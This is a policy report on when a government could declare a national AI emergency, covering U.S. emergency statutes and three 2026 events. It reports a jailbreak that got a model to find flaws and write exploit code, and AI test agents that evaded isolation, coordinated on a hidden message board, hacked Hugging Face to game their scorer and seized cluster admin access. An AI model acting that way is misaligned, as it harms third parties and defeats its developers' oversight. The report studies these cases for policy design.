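# Criteria for Declaring a National AI Emergency

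## What an emergency declaration does

A declaration of a national AI emergency would be a formal finding that an AI capability or event justifies powers a government does not normally use. Many countries have general laws for emergencies such as wars and epidemics, but none has a settled test for when AI has caused one. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, said on the U.S. Senate floor on December 2, 2026, that "in my view AI is a national emergency" and called on Congress to act.

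Senator Bernie Sanders's speech changed no law. In *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, Gioino (2026) pointed out that only the president can formally declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act, and that no vote followed the speech. The Brennan Center (2019), a policy institute that catalogs emergency statutes, counted 13 powers that become available only when Congress declares a national emergency, which one senator cannot do alone.

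Sanders wants his colleagues to pass an ordinary statute. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, his and Casar's summary of the bill, describes an outright ban on any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, any that someone could easily modify to do so, and any able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Other advanced AI development would pause until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and model reviews in place. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, justified the bill by citing recent cases in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control and broken into other companies' systems. The bill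 has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since September. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) reported that Sanders plans to reintroduce it in 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers.

If the bill passed, it would bind companies whether or not anyone had declared an emergency. Emergency powers are for situations where Congress has not passed a law and cannot pass one in time.

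### How the National Emergencies Act works

Presidents declared emergencies long before there was a procedure for doing so. Woodrow Wilson issued the first national emergency proclamation in 1917, and for decades afterwards a single proclamation could activate every standby power. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021) reports that in 1973 a Senate committee found about 470 provisions of federal law giving the executive extraordinary authority in an emergency, most of them inactive until a president invoked them. In 1976, when four declared emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933, Congress passed the National Emergencies Act to make the process more orderly.

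Section 1621 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code authorizes the president to declare a national emergency, and requires the president to send the proclamation to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Under section 1631, nobody may use any emergency power until the president names the provisions of law that officials will act under. The president can name them in the proclamation or in later executive orders.

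A declaration carries no powers of its own, but it makes powers in other laws available. Goitein, in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts 137 such provisions, on subjects from military deployment to agriculture. President Trump, who had taken control of the Washington, D.C., police under a law with a 30-day limit, said he would declare a national emergency to keep control if Congress did not extend the limit. Goitein notes that none of the 137 provisions gives a president any authority over that police force. A president who declared an AI emergency would likewise have to find a statute that authorizes some official to act on an AI company. The Constitution grants the president no express emergency powers.

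The National Emergencies Act does not define "emergency." It sets out how to declare, report and terminate one, and leaves the president to decide what qualifies. The Congressional Research Service has collected several definitions from other sources. A dictionary defines an emergency as "an unforeseen combination of circumstances" that calls for immediate action. In 1934, the Supreme Court stressed urgency, rarity and similarity to a public calamity such as fire or flood. The constitutional scholar Edward Corwin described emergencies as conditions that are too unstable, or recur too rarely, to be handled by rule.

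AI is hard to classify under these definitions. *The Constitution and Emergencies* (Canaparo and Larkin, 2023), a legal memorandum for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that events foreseeable far in advance are not emergencies, because Congress has time to meet and deal with them. Dangerous AI capabilities have been publicly discussed for years, so on this view Congress should already have legislated. But when a particular model acquires such a capability, the timing could still surprise everyone, including its developer. Under a definition based only on foreseeability, AI could therefore qualify as an emergency or not, depending on whether the definition is applied to the specific event or the general danger.

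In practice the president decides what counts as an emergency. According to Goitein, presidents before 2019 mostly declared emergencies to impose foreign sanctions, and the five other declarations all responded to sudden events such as the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. In 2019 Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had declined to fund, and said, "I didn't need to do this." In his second term he declared nine emergencies in eight months.

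Courts are only a partial check on emergency declarations. Healy, of the libertarian Cato Institute, told a Senate committee that judges will probably be reluctant to second-guess a president's view of how serious a threat is. They have been more willing to examine whether the statute allows the action taken under it. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the Supreme Court blocked President Biden's attempt to forgive student loans under an emergency law and struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. A president could therefore declare an AI emergency on weak evidence and keep the declaration in force, even after losing in court over a specific order. Any standard for the evidence would have to come from Congress or from the president's self-restraint.

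### Declaration, determination and order

Public argument about an "AI emergency" tends to run together three different legal acts.

A declaration is the public act just described. It covers the whole country and makes extra powers available.

A determination is a finding of fact that a statute requires a named official or body to make before anyone can use the statute. Many determinations are unrelated to a declared emergency. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum on what the government could already do about AI, describes one under the Defense Production Act. Before spending money under Title III of that law, the president must find that a resource is essential to the national defense and that the spending is the most cost-effective and expedient way to meet a shortfall. The president cannot delegate that finding. Biden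 issued such a determination in March 2023 for printed circuit boards and advanced chip packaging.

In this report, an emergency order is a binding instruction to one company about one AI model. It may follow from a declaration. Trump's declared energy emergency works in roughly this way. *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), from the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, describes how the administration used the declaration to justify orders overriding the planned retirement of coal and gas plants. The program considers the legal basis for this shaky.

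The government can also issue orders without declaring an emergency. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, unless it accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. The company was refusing to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hegseth did not need a national emergency to make the threat. The order would have removed restrictions on a model, whereas most advocates of AI emergency powers want to add them. Criteria for using power over developers therefore need to specify which purposes qualify.

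The distinction also affects how much evidence to demand, since it would be odd to require the same proof for a national declaration as for an order to delay one model. The order burdens one company and its customers, and officials can lift it if they turn out to be wrong. A declaration gives a president access to more than a hundred powers, including powers to freeze Americans' assets and control domestic transportation, and the president can invoke more of them in a later order.

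### Existing powers that could reach AI

The Institute for Law & AI concluded that existing law could not support a full system for tracking and licensing advanced AI. An emergency may require much less, perhaps only delaying one release by a few weeks. Four laws come up most often.

| Law | What it allows | Finding it needs | Declared emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Blocking transactions, freezing assets | An unusual and extraordinary threat, wholly or substantially from abroad | Yes |
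| Defense Production Act (1950) | Putting government orders first, compelling contracts, allocating goods and services, collecting information | The step serves the "national defense" | No |
| Communications Act (1934), section 606 | Seizing or closing wire communication facilities | A state or threat of war involving the United States | A proclamation of war or threat of war |
| Export control law | Requiring a license before software, data or goods go to foreign countries or foreign nationals | Usually a national security or foreign policy reason | No |

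The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the basis for most declared emergencies, including 69 of the 78 that Healy counted since 1977. Presidents have used it mainly to sanction foreign governments and groups, but it doesn't exempt Americans. Healy describes the case of Garad Jama, a naturalized citizen who ran a money-wiring business in Minneapolis. In November 2001, federal agents sealed his office and froze his bank accounts over suspected terrorist links, leaving him unable to pay rent or buy groceries. Nine months later, after a lawsuit, the government took him off the sanctions list for lack of evidence. A similar freeze would quickly stop an AI company, because it could no longer pay for computing power. But IEEPA requires the threat to have a foreign source, and a model built and run by an American company might not meet that requirement. Outright seizure is harder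 still, because according to Goitein the law permits it only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only for property belonging to a foreign enemy.

The government can use the Defense Production Act without a foreign threat or an emergency declaration. The act's definition of "national defense," which the Mercatus Center quotes, covers homeland security and emergency preparedness as well as military production. The best-established power under the act lets the government require suppliers to fill its orders first. A broader power lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that, in theory, officials could allocate scarce chips only to developers that met safety requirements, or order the rest to prioritize other work over dangerous models. The institute says this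 would be an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act and thinks it unlikely.

I would be wary of relying on this law too, partly because Congress wrote it to get things made. Rozenshtein points to a regulation that, by default, lets a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. Courts also distrust claims of broad power based on vague wording.

The act gives the government clearer authority to gather information. Biden used it in Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, to require developers to report on their training runs, the security of their model weights and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. An official making a determination about a model would want those records. Another provision shields companies from antitrust suits when they act under a voluntary agreement the president has approved, and the Institute for Law & AI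 thinks such an agreement could cover a joint pause in large training runs. As of February 2026, the act's latest extension ran through September 2026, so any plan to use it after that depends on Congress having renewed it.

Section 606 of the Communications Act is the bluntest of the four. Healy cites it as a potential internet "kill switch" because it lets a president seize or close "any facility or station for wire communication." A president might use it to cut a data center off from its users. But the president must first proclaim a state or threat of war, and an accident at an American laboratory is hard to describe in those terms. A cyberattack by a hostile state using AI would come closer to meeting that requirement.

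Of these laws, export control is the one the government has used. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system, and its definition of "export" includes showing controlled material to a foreign national inside the United States. A license requirement on a model can therefore affect a developer's own foreign staff as well as its customers abroad. The bureau keeps a list of more than 3,000 controlled items. CSET's *Don't Forget the Catch-All* also describes the bureau's end-use controls, which date from the early 1990s and cover widely available goods that could help in making weapons. Some of these rules give the bureau a power close to an emergency order, because it can send a single company an "is informed" letter telling it that a given action needs a license.

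Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* records that the government used the Export Control Reform Act against Anthropic in June 2026. The Center for American Progress called this step unprecedented. But export rules generally do not cover software published for anyone to use, so they are little help once a model's weights are freely available online.

Officials can also ask a company to cooperate voluntarily. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) cites reports that the administration requested a staggered release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, starting with a small group of approved organizations. A company that knows what the government could do to it has reason to agree. Such requests are fast, but they require no finding and leave courts and congressional committees very little to review.

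For a model made in the United States, the most usable powers don't require a declared emergency, and none of the four clearly authorizes an order to stop training. Declaring an AI emergency under current law would therefore add less than one might expect. Criteria would be more useful if they applied to determinations and orders as well as to the declaration.

### What a set of criteria has to settle

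Sanders's speech is a useful place to see what present law leaves open. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reported that he spoke of lost jobs, privacy, children's well-being, November's technology outages and the possible end of humanity. A workable test would have to answer five questions about a list like that:

- What triggers it? Lost jobs are a harm already under discussion in economic terms, an outage is an incident, and a model that could escape control is a capability that may not yet have hurt anyone. The National Emergencies Act does not choose among them.
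- How sure must the government be? Sanders allowed that the experts' fears might prove misplaced and said he would "rather be safe than sorry." That is a position on acceptable error, and a statute would need to state one more exactly.
- Who certifies the facts? Today the president can do so alone, with no duty under the declaration procedure to consult anyone who has tested the model.
- What does the public get to see? The president must publish the proclamation and name the statutes. Neither of those steps requires publishing the evidence.
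- When does it end? A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, a period that bears no relation to how long a dangerous model stays dangerous.

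## Three events of 2026 to test criteria against

These five questions are easier to judge against real events, and three from 2026 are useful. In June the Commerce Department forced two AI models offline without public evidence that either had hurt anyone. In July AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. In November a run of technology outages drew attention to AI, although officials found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures.

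### The export-control letter of June 12

In April, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first gave it to only 12 American technology and financial firms, so that they could repair their systems before attackers found the same flaws. On June 9, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of such partners and Fable 5 to the public. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 came with much stronger safeguards against use for hacking.

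The government knew about Fable 5 before the launch. In the preceding weeks, U.S. and British government testers, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that the government did not object.

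Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials on Thursday, June 11. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reported.

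According to Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat," without saying what the threat was. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, and PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reported that the president had agreed with Amazon's concerns. Some officials were worried well before Amazon called. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organizations that would get Mythos and, after the administration approved it, added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. According to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency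 export controls before Fable 5 came out.

The order was an "is informed" letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security, and it stayed confidential until Bloomberg published it four days later. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that the stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the legal bases as a statutory power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a regulation on exports that could end up with foreign military intelligence.

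That regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model over the internet is an export. The bureau advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority.

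Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off everyone, Americans included.

The administration described the order as a last resort. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also reports an official's view that no other model on the market posed the same risk, because none had reached Mythos's level. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* gives those concerns as a further reason for the order, though it was unclear which organization had gained access to Mythos or how the White House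 had learned of it. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed nothing special. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set by statute and grounded in technical facts.

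Anthropic had an obvious interest in this reading, and it ran the comparison itself. But both sides could be right, because they were partly arguing about different things. Officials stressed what the underlying model could do, and Anthropic agrees that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had unlocked very little of that ability.

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On June 26 he allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organizations and to Anthropic's foreign staff, while Fable 5 stayed restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* notes that he reserved the right to change that list at any time. On June 30, after 18 days, he withdrew all the controls, and users got Fable 5 back the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists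 what Anthropic had agreed to: finding and fixing security risks, working with the government on protocols for these and future models, and reporting malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not meet these commitments. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests.

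In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, answered questions about the order at a House hearing. He said that no interagency review had taken place and that the rules did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but the bureau can issue an "is informed" letter without their sign-off. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, researchers at that center tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic does not say when they reached that view. If they held it before June 12, the order went against the government's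 own testers on the safeguards and would have needed some other basis.

An emergency rule would have had to specify whether a dangerous model behind safeguards is enough to justify a declaration, or whether someone must first show a way past the safeguards. It would also have had to require a comparison with other models, since withdrawing one does little good if attackers can get the same help from another, and set a deadline for the developer to respond. Ninety minutes could be reasonable if a foreign intelligence service were using the model at that moment, but it is hard to defend for a jailbreak of disputed severity in a model that government testers had worked on for weeks.

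### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It used a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve data as proof. OpenAI ran the models with reduced safeguards to see their full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but failed at both. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

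*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task and took part anyway.

The explanation of the agents' motive changed after investigators had more time. In its first account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. METR concluded in August that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They also believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. The scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them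 nothing.

METR's counts are good evidence of scale but should be read with some caution. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The investigation stopped at July 13, so it left out what the agents did next inside OpenAI's own network.

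For an emergency rule, what people knew on each date matters as much as the scale. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the chronology:

- **Late May:** An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication.
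- **July 11 to 13:** Agents broke into Hugging Face, whose security team detected and stopped them.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack. It knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).
- **July 19:** An alert led OpenAI to investigate. That day its agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters.
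- **July 20:** OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack.
- **July 21:** OpenAI publicly disclosed its role.

People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the hacking only after the FBI had received a report, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

The known damage was small. The agents took limited private data from Hugging Face and copied some private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI said the events had not affected its own customers' data. It still called the incident a "warning shot," and Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien write in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that they know of no earlier case in which an AI system, against its developer's intentions, picked a target and carried out an attack from start to finish.

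The federal government mostly watched the incident. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported on July 23 that President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing and was monitoring it. The article also reported that members of Congress had proposed bills, including one that would let officials order a shutdown. On July 31, Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI about the limits of its guardrails and the security of its testing. No federal rule had required the company to report the incident, and Covino and colleagues think it probably fell below state reporting thresholds too. OpenAI itself chose to stop the test runs, lock away the research model and delay some training.

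Less than six weeks earlier, the same administration had restricted two models about a day after a warning. Timing partly explains the difference. By the time OpenAI came forward, the attack on Hugging Face had been over for eight days and the company was already shutting things down, so an emergency order would have added little.

An order would have been more useful on July 16, when Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and the agents responsible were still loose inside OpenAI's network. But the model had not been identified, so officials would not have known where to send the order. An emergency rule would have had to specify whether officials could act before anyone had identified the developer, perhaps by requiring every leading lab to check its own systems. It would also have had to specify whether to judge limited harm only by the damage done or also by what it reveals about the models.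 The stolen data would not justify emergency powers, but hundreds of agents working together to get around their developer's controls might. A rule that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered this incident.

### The outages of November 11 to 17

On November 11 a global failure at Microsoft interrupted Outlook, Teams and the company's AI assistant, Copilot. Over the following days problems surfaced at JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a communications breakdown at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights for hours. The Associated Press story *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a public reaction of annoyance, jokes and conspiracy theories.

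The outages appeared to have ordinary causes, such as routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. Microsoft cited, in part, a failure during a recent server upgrade. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages shared a cause or that criminals were behind them.

AI played an indirect part in the NSA's outage. AI tools are uncovering more software flaws, and organizations are hurrying to patch them before hackers can use them, but patching can itself break systems. The director of national intelligence attributed the outage to this kind of patching. Whether that makes it an "AI event" depends on how far back one traces the causes. A definition broad enough to include it would also include a lot of routine computer maintenance.

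The disruption reached far more people than the break-in at Hugging Face. By November 16 an official would have known that office software, air travel and banking had all had problems within a week, but might not yet have known why. A rule based only on harm could have led to the declaration of an AI emergency at that point. If the rule also required evidence that AI was the cause, it would have needed to specify who investigates, how quickly, and what the government may do in the meantime. Officials could not have dismissed the possibility of an attack either. Grantham-Philips and colleagues also mention a cyberattack that breached an unclassified CIA system, and someone would have had to distinguish a case like that from the ordinary failures around it.

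The usual emergency measures would not have helped much either. Taking an AI model offline would not have restored email or flights. An order to slow patching might have prevented some glitches, but would have left known flaws open to attackers for longer. Sanders still included the outages in his December 2 speech, two weeks after officials said they saw no link.

| Kind of case | Event | Harm known at the time | Federal response |
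|---|---|---|---|
| Capability without known harm | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | None made public | Export controls about a day after Amazon's warning, withdrawn after 18 days |
| Incident with limited harm | Hugging Face break-in, July | Limited private data taken | White House monitoring, a letter from Congress, proposed bills |
| Apparent event without an AI cause | Technology outages, November | Grounded flights, lost email, banking delays | A statement that nothing pointed to a link or an attack |

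## Choosing the trigger: capability, incident or harm

An emergency rule could be triggered by what a model can do, by an event such as the theft of a model, or by deaths and damage that have already happened. The earlier the rule is triggered, the more harm officials can still prevent, but the less certain they can be that the danger is real.

### The case for each trigger

The case for acting on capability alone is that some harms cannot be undone. To run a model, a person needs its weights, the numbers that training produces. Once weights have been stolen or published, the developer cannot get the copies back. A government order would still bind the developer, but not the people holding copies. An order may therefore work only if the government issues it before anything has visibly gone wrong.

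Economists have a formal version of this argument. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1974 result by Arrow and Fisher. When an action may do permanent damage and its consequences are uncertain, there is value in being able to decide later with better information. Acting now gives up that value, so the expected benefits of acting must be large enough to outweigh the loss. A developer that delays a release by a month can still publish the weights later, but it can't undo publication. The argument supports short measures that officials can lift, but it gives weaker support to a national declaration, which could itself do lasting damage.

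Harm can also arrive too fast for anyone to respond. In the "flash crash" of 2010, a large sell order set off similar trading programs and briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value within fifteen minutes. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Nobody could have made a finding of fact that quickly, so the rule for halting trading has to be set in advance.

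But some capabilities are hard to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, noted that metrics for loss of control and for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, do not exist yet. Also, as other developers catch up, more models would meet a capability trigger, and an emergency based on it might never end.

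Harm is much easier to verify. Journalists and courts can count deaths or check whether a power grid failed, and a president would struggle to invent either. Goitein points out that unlawful crossings were near a 40-year low when the president declared the border emergency in 2019. A rule requiring recent, measurable harm would have let opponents use that figure to challenge the declaration in court.

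Waiting for harm means there will be victims. Another drawback is that the people who notice the danger often cannot see the damage. A developer may know that someone has stolen its model weights but cannot tell what the thieves do with them, while hospitals or power companies may see the damage without knowing about the theft.

Incidents fall between capability and harm. Investigators can confirm a theft of weights or a loss of control, and either can come well before any large harm. Other dangerous industries already work this way. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) describes a 2024 case in which an American nuclear utility had to notify its regulator because a plant's secondary containment had not worked for eight hours, even though there was no sign of a meltdown. The weakness of an incident trigger is that someone has to list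 the incidents in advance, and the list may not include a new kind of failure.

### Frazier's objection to acting early

In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, published by the Cato Institute in October 2026, Kevin Frazier argues that growing concern about catastrophic AI risks threatens to normalize the use of emergency powers by state and federal officials "before any actual emergency occurs." Frazier does not dismiss the possibility of such an emergency, and wrote *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (2024) about how state governments would carry on after one.

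Other legal writers share the worry about emergency powers in general. In a chapter abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026), two law professors write that many of these powers have become "near-blank checks that the executive can invoke at will." In *Justice Gorsuch on Abuse of Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) reports that Supreme Court Justice Gorsuch recently decried a situation where "everything is an emergency."

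The June order against Anthropic partly supports Frazier's view, because it came without public evidence of harm. But it did not depend on a declared emergency, so a strict harm test for declarations would not have stopped it. Such a test might even encourage officials to rely on vaguer laws.

Much also depends on what counts as an "actual emergency." After the meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania's governor took around 56 hours to announce a partial evacuation, according to Ortega. Evacuations are meant to move people before they are hurt, so few would say the governor had to wait for casualties. Likewise, if thieves held the weights of a model that could help them make a biological weapon, a government that waited for the first victims would give up its best chance to prevent more.

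Frazier's objection is therefore strongest against declarations based on general forecasts about AI, which a president could cite at any time. It is weaker against an order that affects one model, follows an event outsiders can verify, and expires soon.

### Ortega's incident regime

Ortega, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, proposes a way to define incidents without listing them all in advance. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case," a structured argument that the model does not pose unacceptable risks to national security. Each claim would need evidence. For a claim about hacking, this might be a trial showing that novices find no more software flaws with the model than without it.

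After release, any event that weakens one of these claims would count as an incident. Suppose a developer has claimed that its model cannot meaningfully help someone without cybersecurity expertise to intercept communications at critical infrastructure, but then discovers the model coaching a user through such an attack on an electricity substation. The claim is false, so the developer must report the event. Its staff do not have to judge whether the attack could become a national disaster, which they might be poorly placed to do.

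The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident. The agency would coordinate an emergency response if one was needed, for example by helping electricity companies restore the grid. Afterwards it could investigate the cause, with access to the model and the developer's documents, and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

Ortega acknowledges that developers could reduce their reporting duties by claiming less. He suggests that the agency review each case in advance and insist on broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But this brings back some of the vagueness he wants to avoid, because many events could weaken a claim that broad. He also does not say how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim.

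His proposal covers only publicly released systems, so it would not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test. He notes that developers could in principle write cases covering internal use too. If OpenAI had done so, it would presumably have claimed that its test agents could not reach the internet. Its staff saw forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, which would have contradicted that claim.

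That would have been a valuable warning. But a contradicted claim shows only that the developer was wrong about something, and most such errors would not justify emergency powers.

### The eight criteria of Gomez and colleagues

Gomez and colleagues ask when an AI incident needs an international response, beyond what one country can handle. Their answer is a sequence of questions that ends in escalation, a lesser "alert," or no action:

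1. **Was AI a cause?** Assessors record high, medium or low confidence. If confidence is low, they keep the case open while they investigate.
2. **Is the system in scope?** The framework excludes no field, not even the military.
3. **Has an immediate trigger occurred?** There are three: an AI has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone has taken the weights of a model that would be dangerous without its safeguards, and nobody has confirmed containment; or a developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down its system. Any of these means escalation.
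4. **Is it part of a pattern?** Assessors combine incidents that share a root cause and fall within about 30, 60 or 90 days of each other, depending on the kind of cause.
5. **How severe is the harm?** Harm at either of the top two levels of a five-level scale means escalation.
6. **Is it crossing borders?** Confirmed harm in two countries is enough. So is spreading harm that another country must help contain.
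7. **Is any of the harm permanent, with consequences abroad?** If so, assessors escalate even when the incident itself is over.
8. **Was it a near miss?** If the harm would have been severe, and the same failure could affect other developers or countries, the result is an alert.

The immediate triggers do not require anyone to have been hurt. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that there is little time to intervene in these cases, and that no single organization can see the whole path from the event to the harm.

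Assessors judge permanence by estimating *D*, the share of the change that nobody can reverse, on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimate *D* separately for stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state and repairing the effects on society. If nobody can regain control, *D* is 1 for that step and the two after it. Assessors rarely know the true figure early on, so they start from the worst case that fits the first reports and revise it later.

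That default is reasonable for calling in other governments, where the main losses from a mistake are time and some credibility. It would be risky as a test for emergency powers, because early reports of an AI incident will often be consistent with a terrible event. A national rule could use the same questions but require more evidence before the government compels anyone to act.

Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten real incidents. Five led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no action. One of the five escalations concerned psychological harm from chatbots and was based partly on OpenAI's disclosure that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors such as signs of psychosis or suicidal thoughts. This harm fits poorly with the usual idea of an emergency because it is a continuing condition that Congress has time to address, though it may well deserve international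 attention. Gomez and colleagues also dismissed Israel's reported use of AI for military targeting as out of scope, although their framework excludes no field. An American rule would have to specify whether it covers the government's own military systems.

### Why a duty to report is not an emergency test

Some laws already require developers to report AI incidents, and borrowing their definitions would be convenient. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of frontier models, while the EU AI Act covers many kinds of AI. The laws treat the two most obvious early warnings quite differently.

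| Law | Theft of model weights | Loss of control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (as the legislature passed it in June 2025) | Reportable if it is evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | A model acting without a user's request is reportable on the same condition | 72 hours |
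| EU AI Act | Reportable if it leads to a listed harm | Reportable if it leads to a listed harm | Without undue delay for the most advanced general-purpose models; five days for weight theft under a voluntary code |

SB 53 also requires developers to report harm from a "catastrophic risk," meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. Only one of the law's four categories of reportable incident requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

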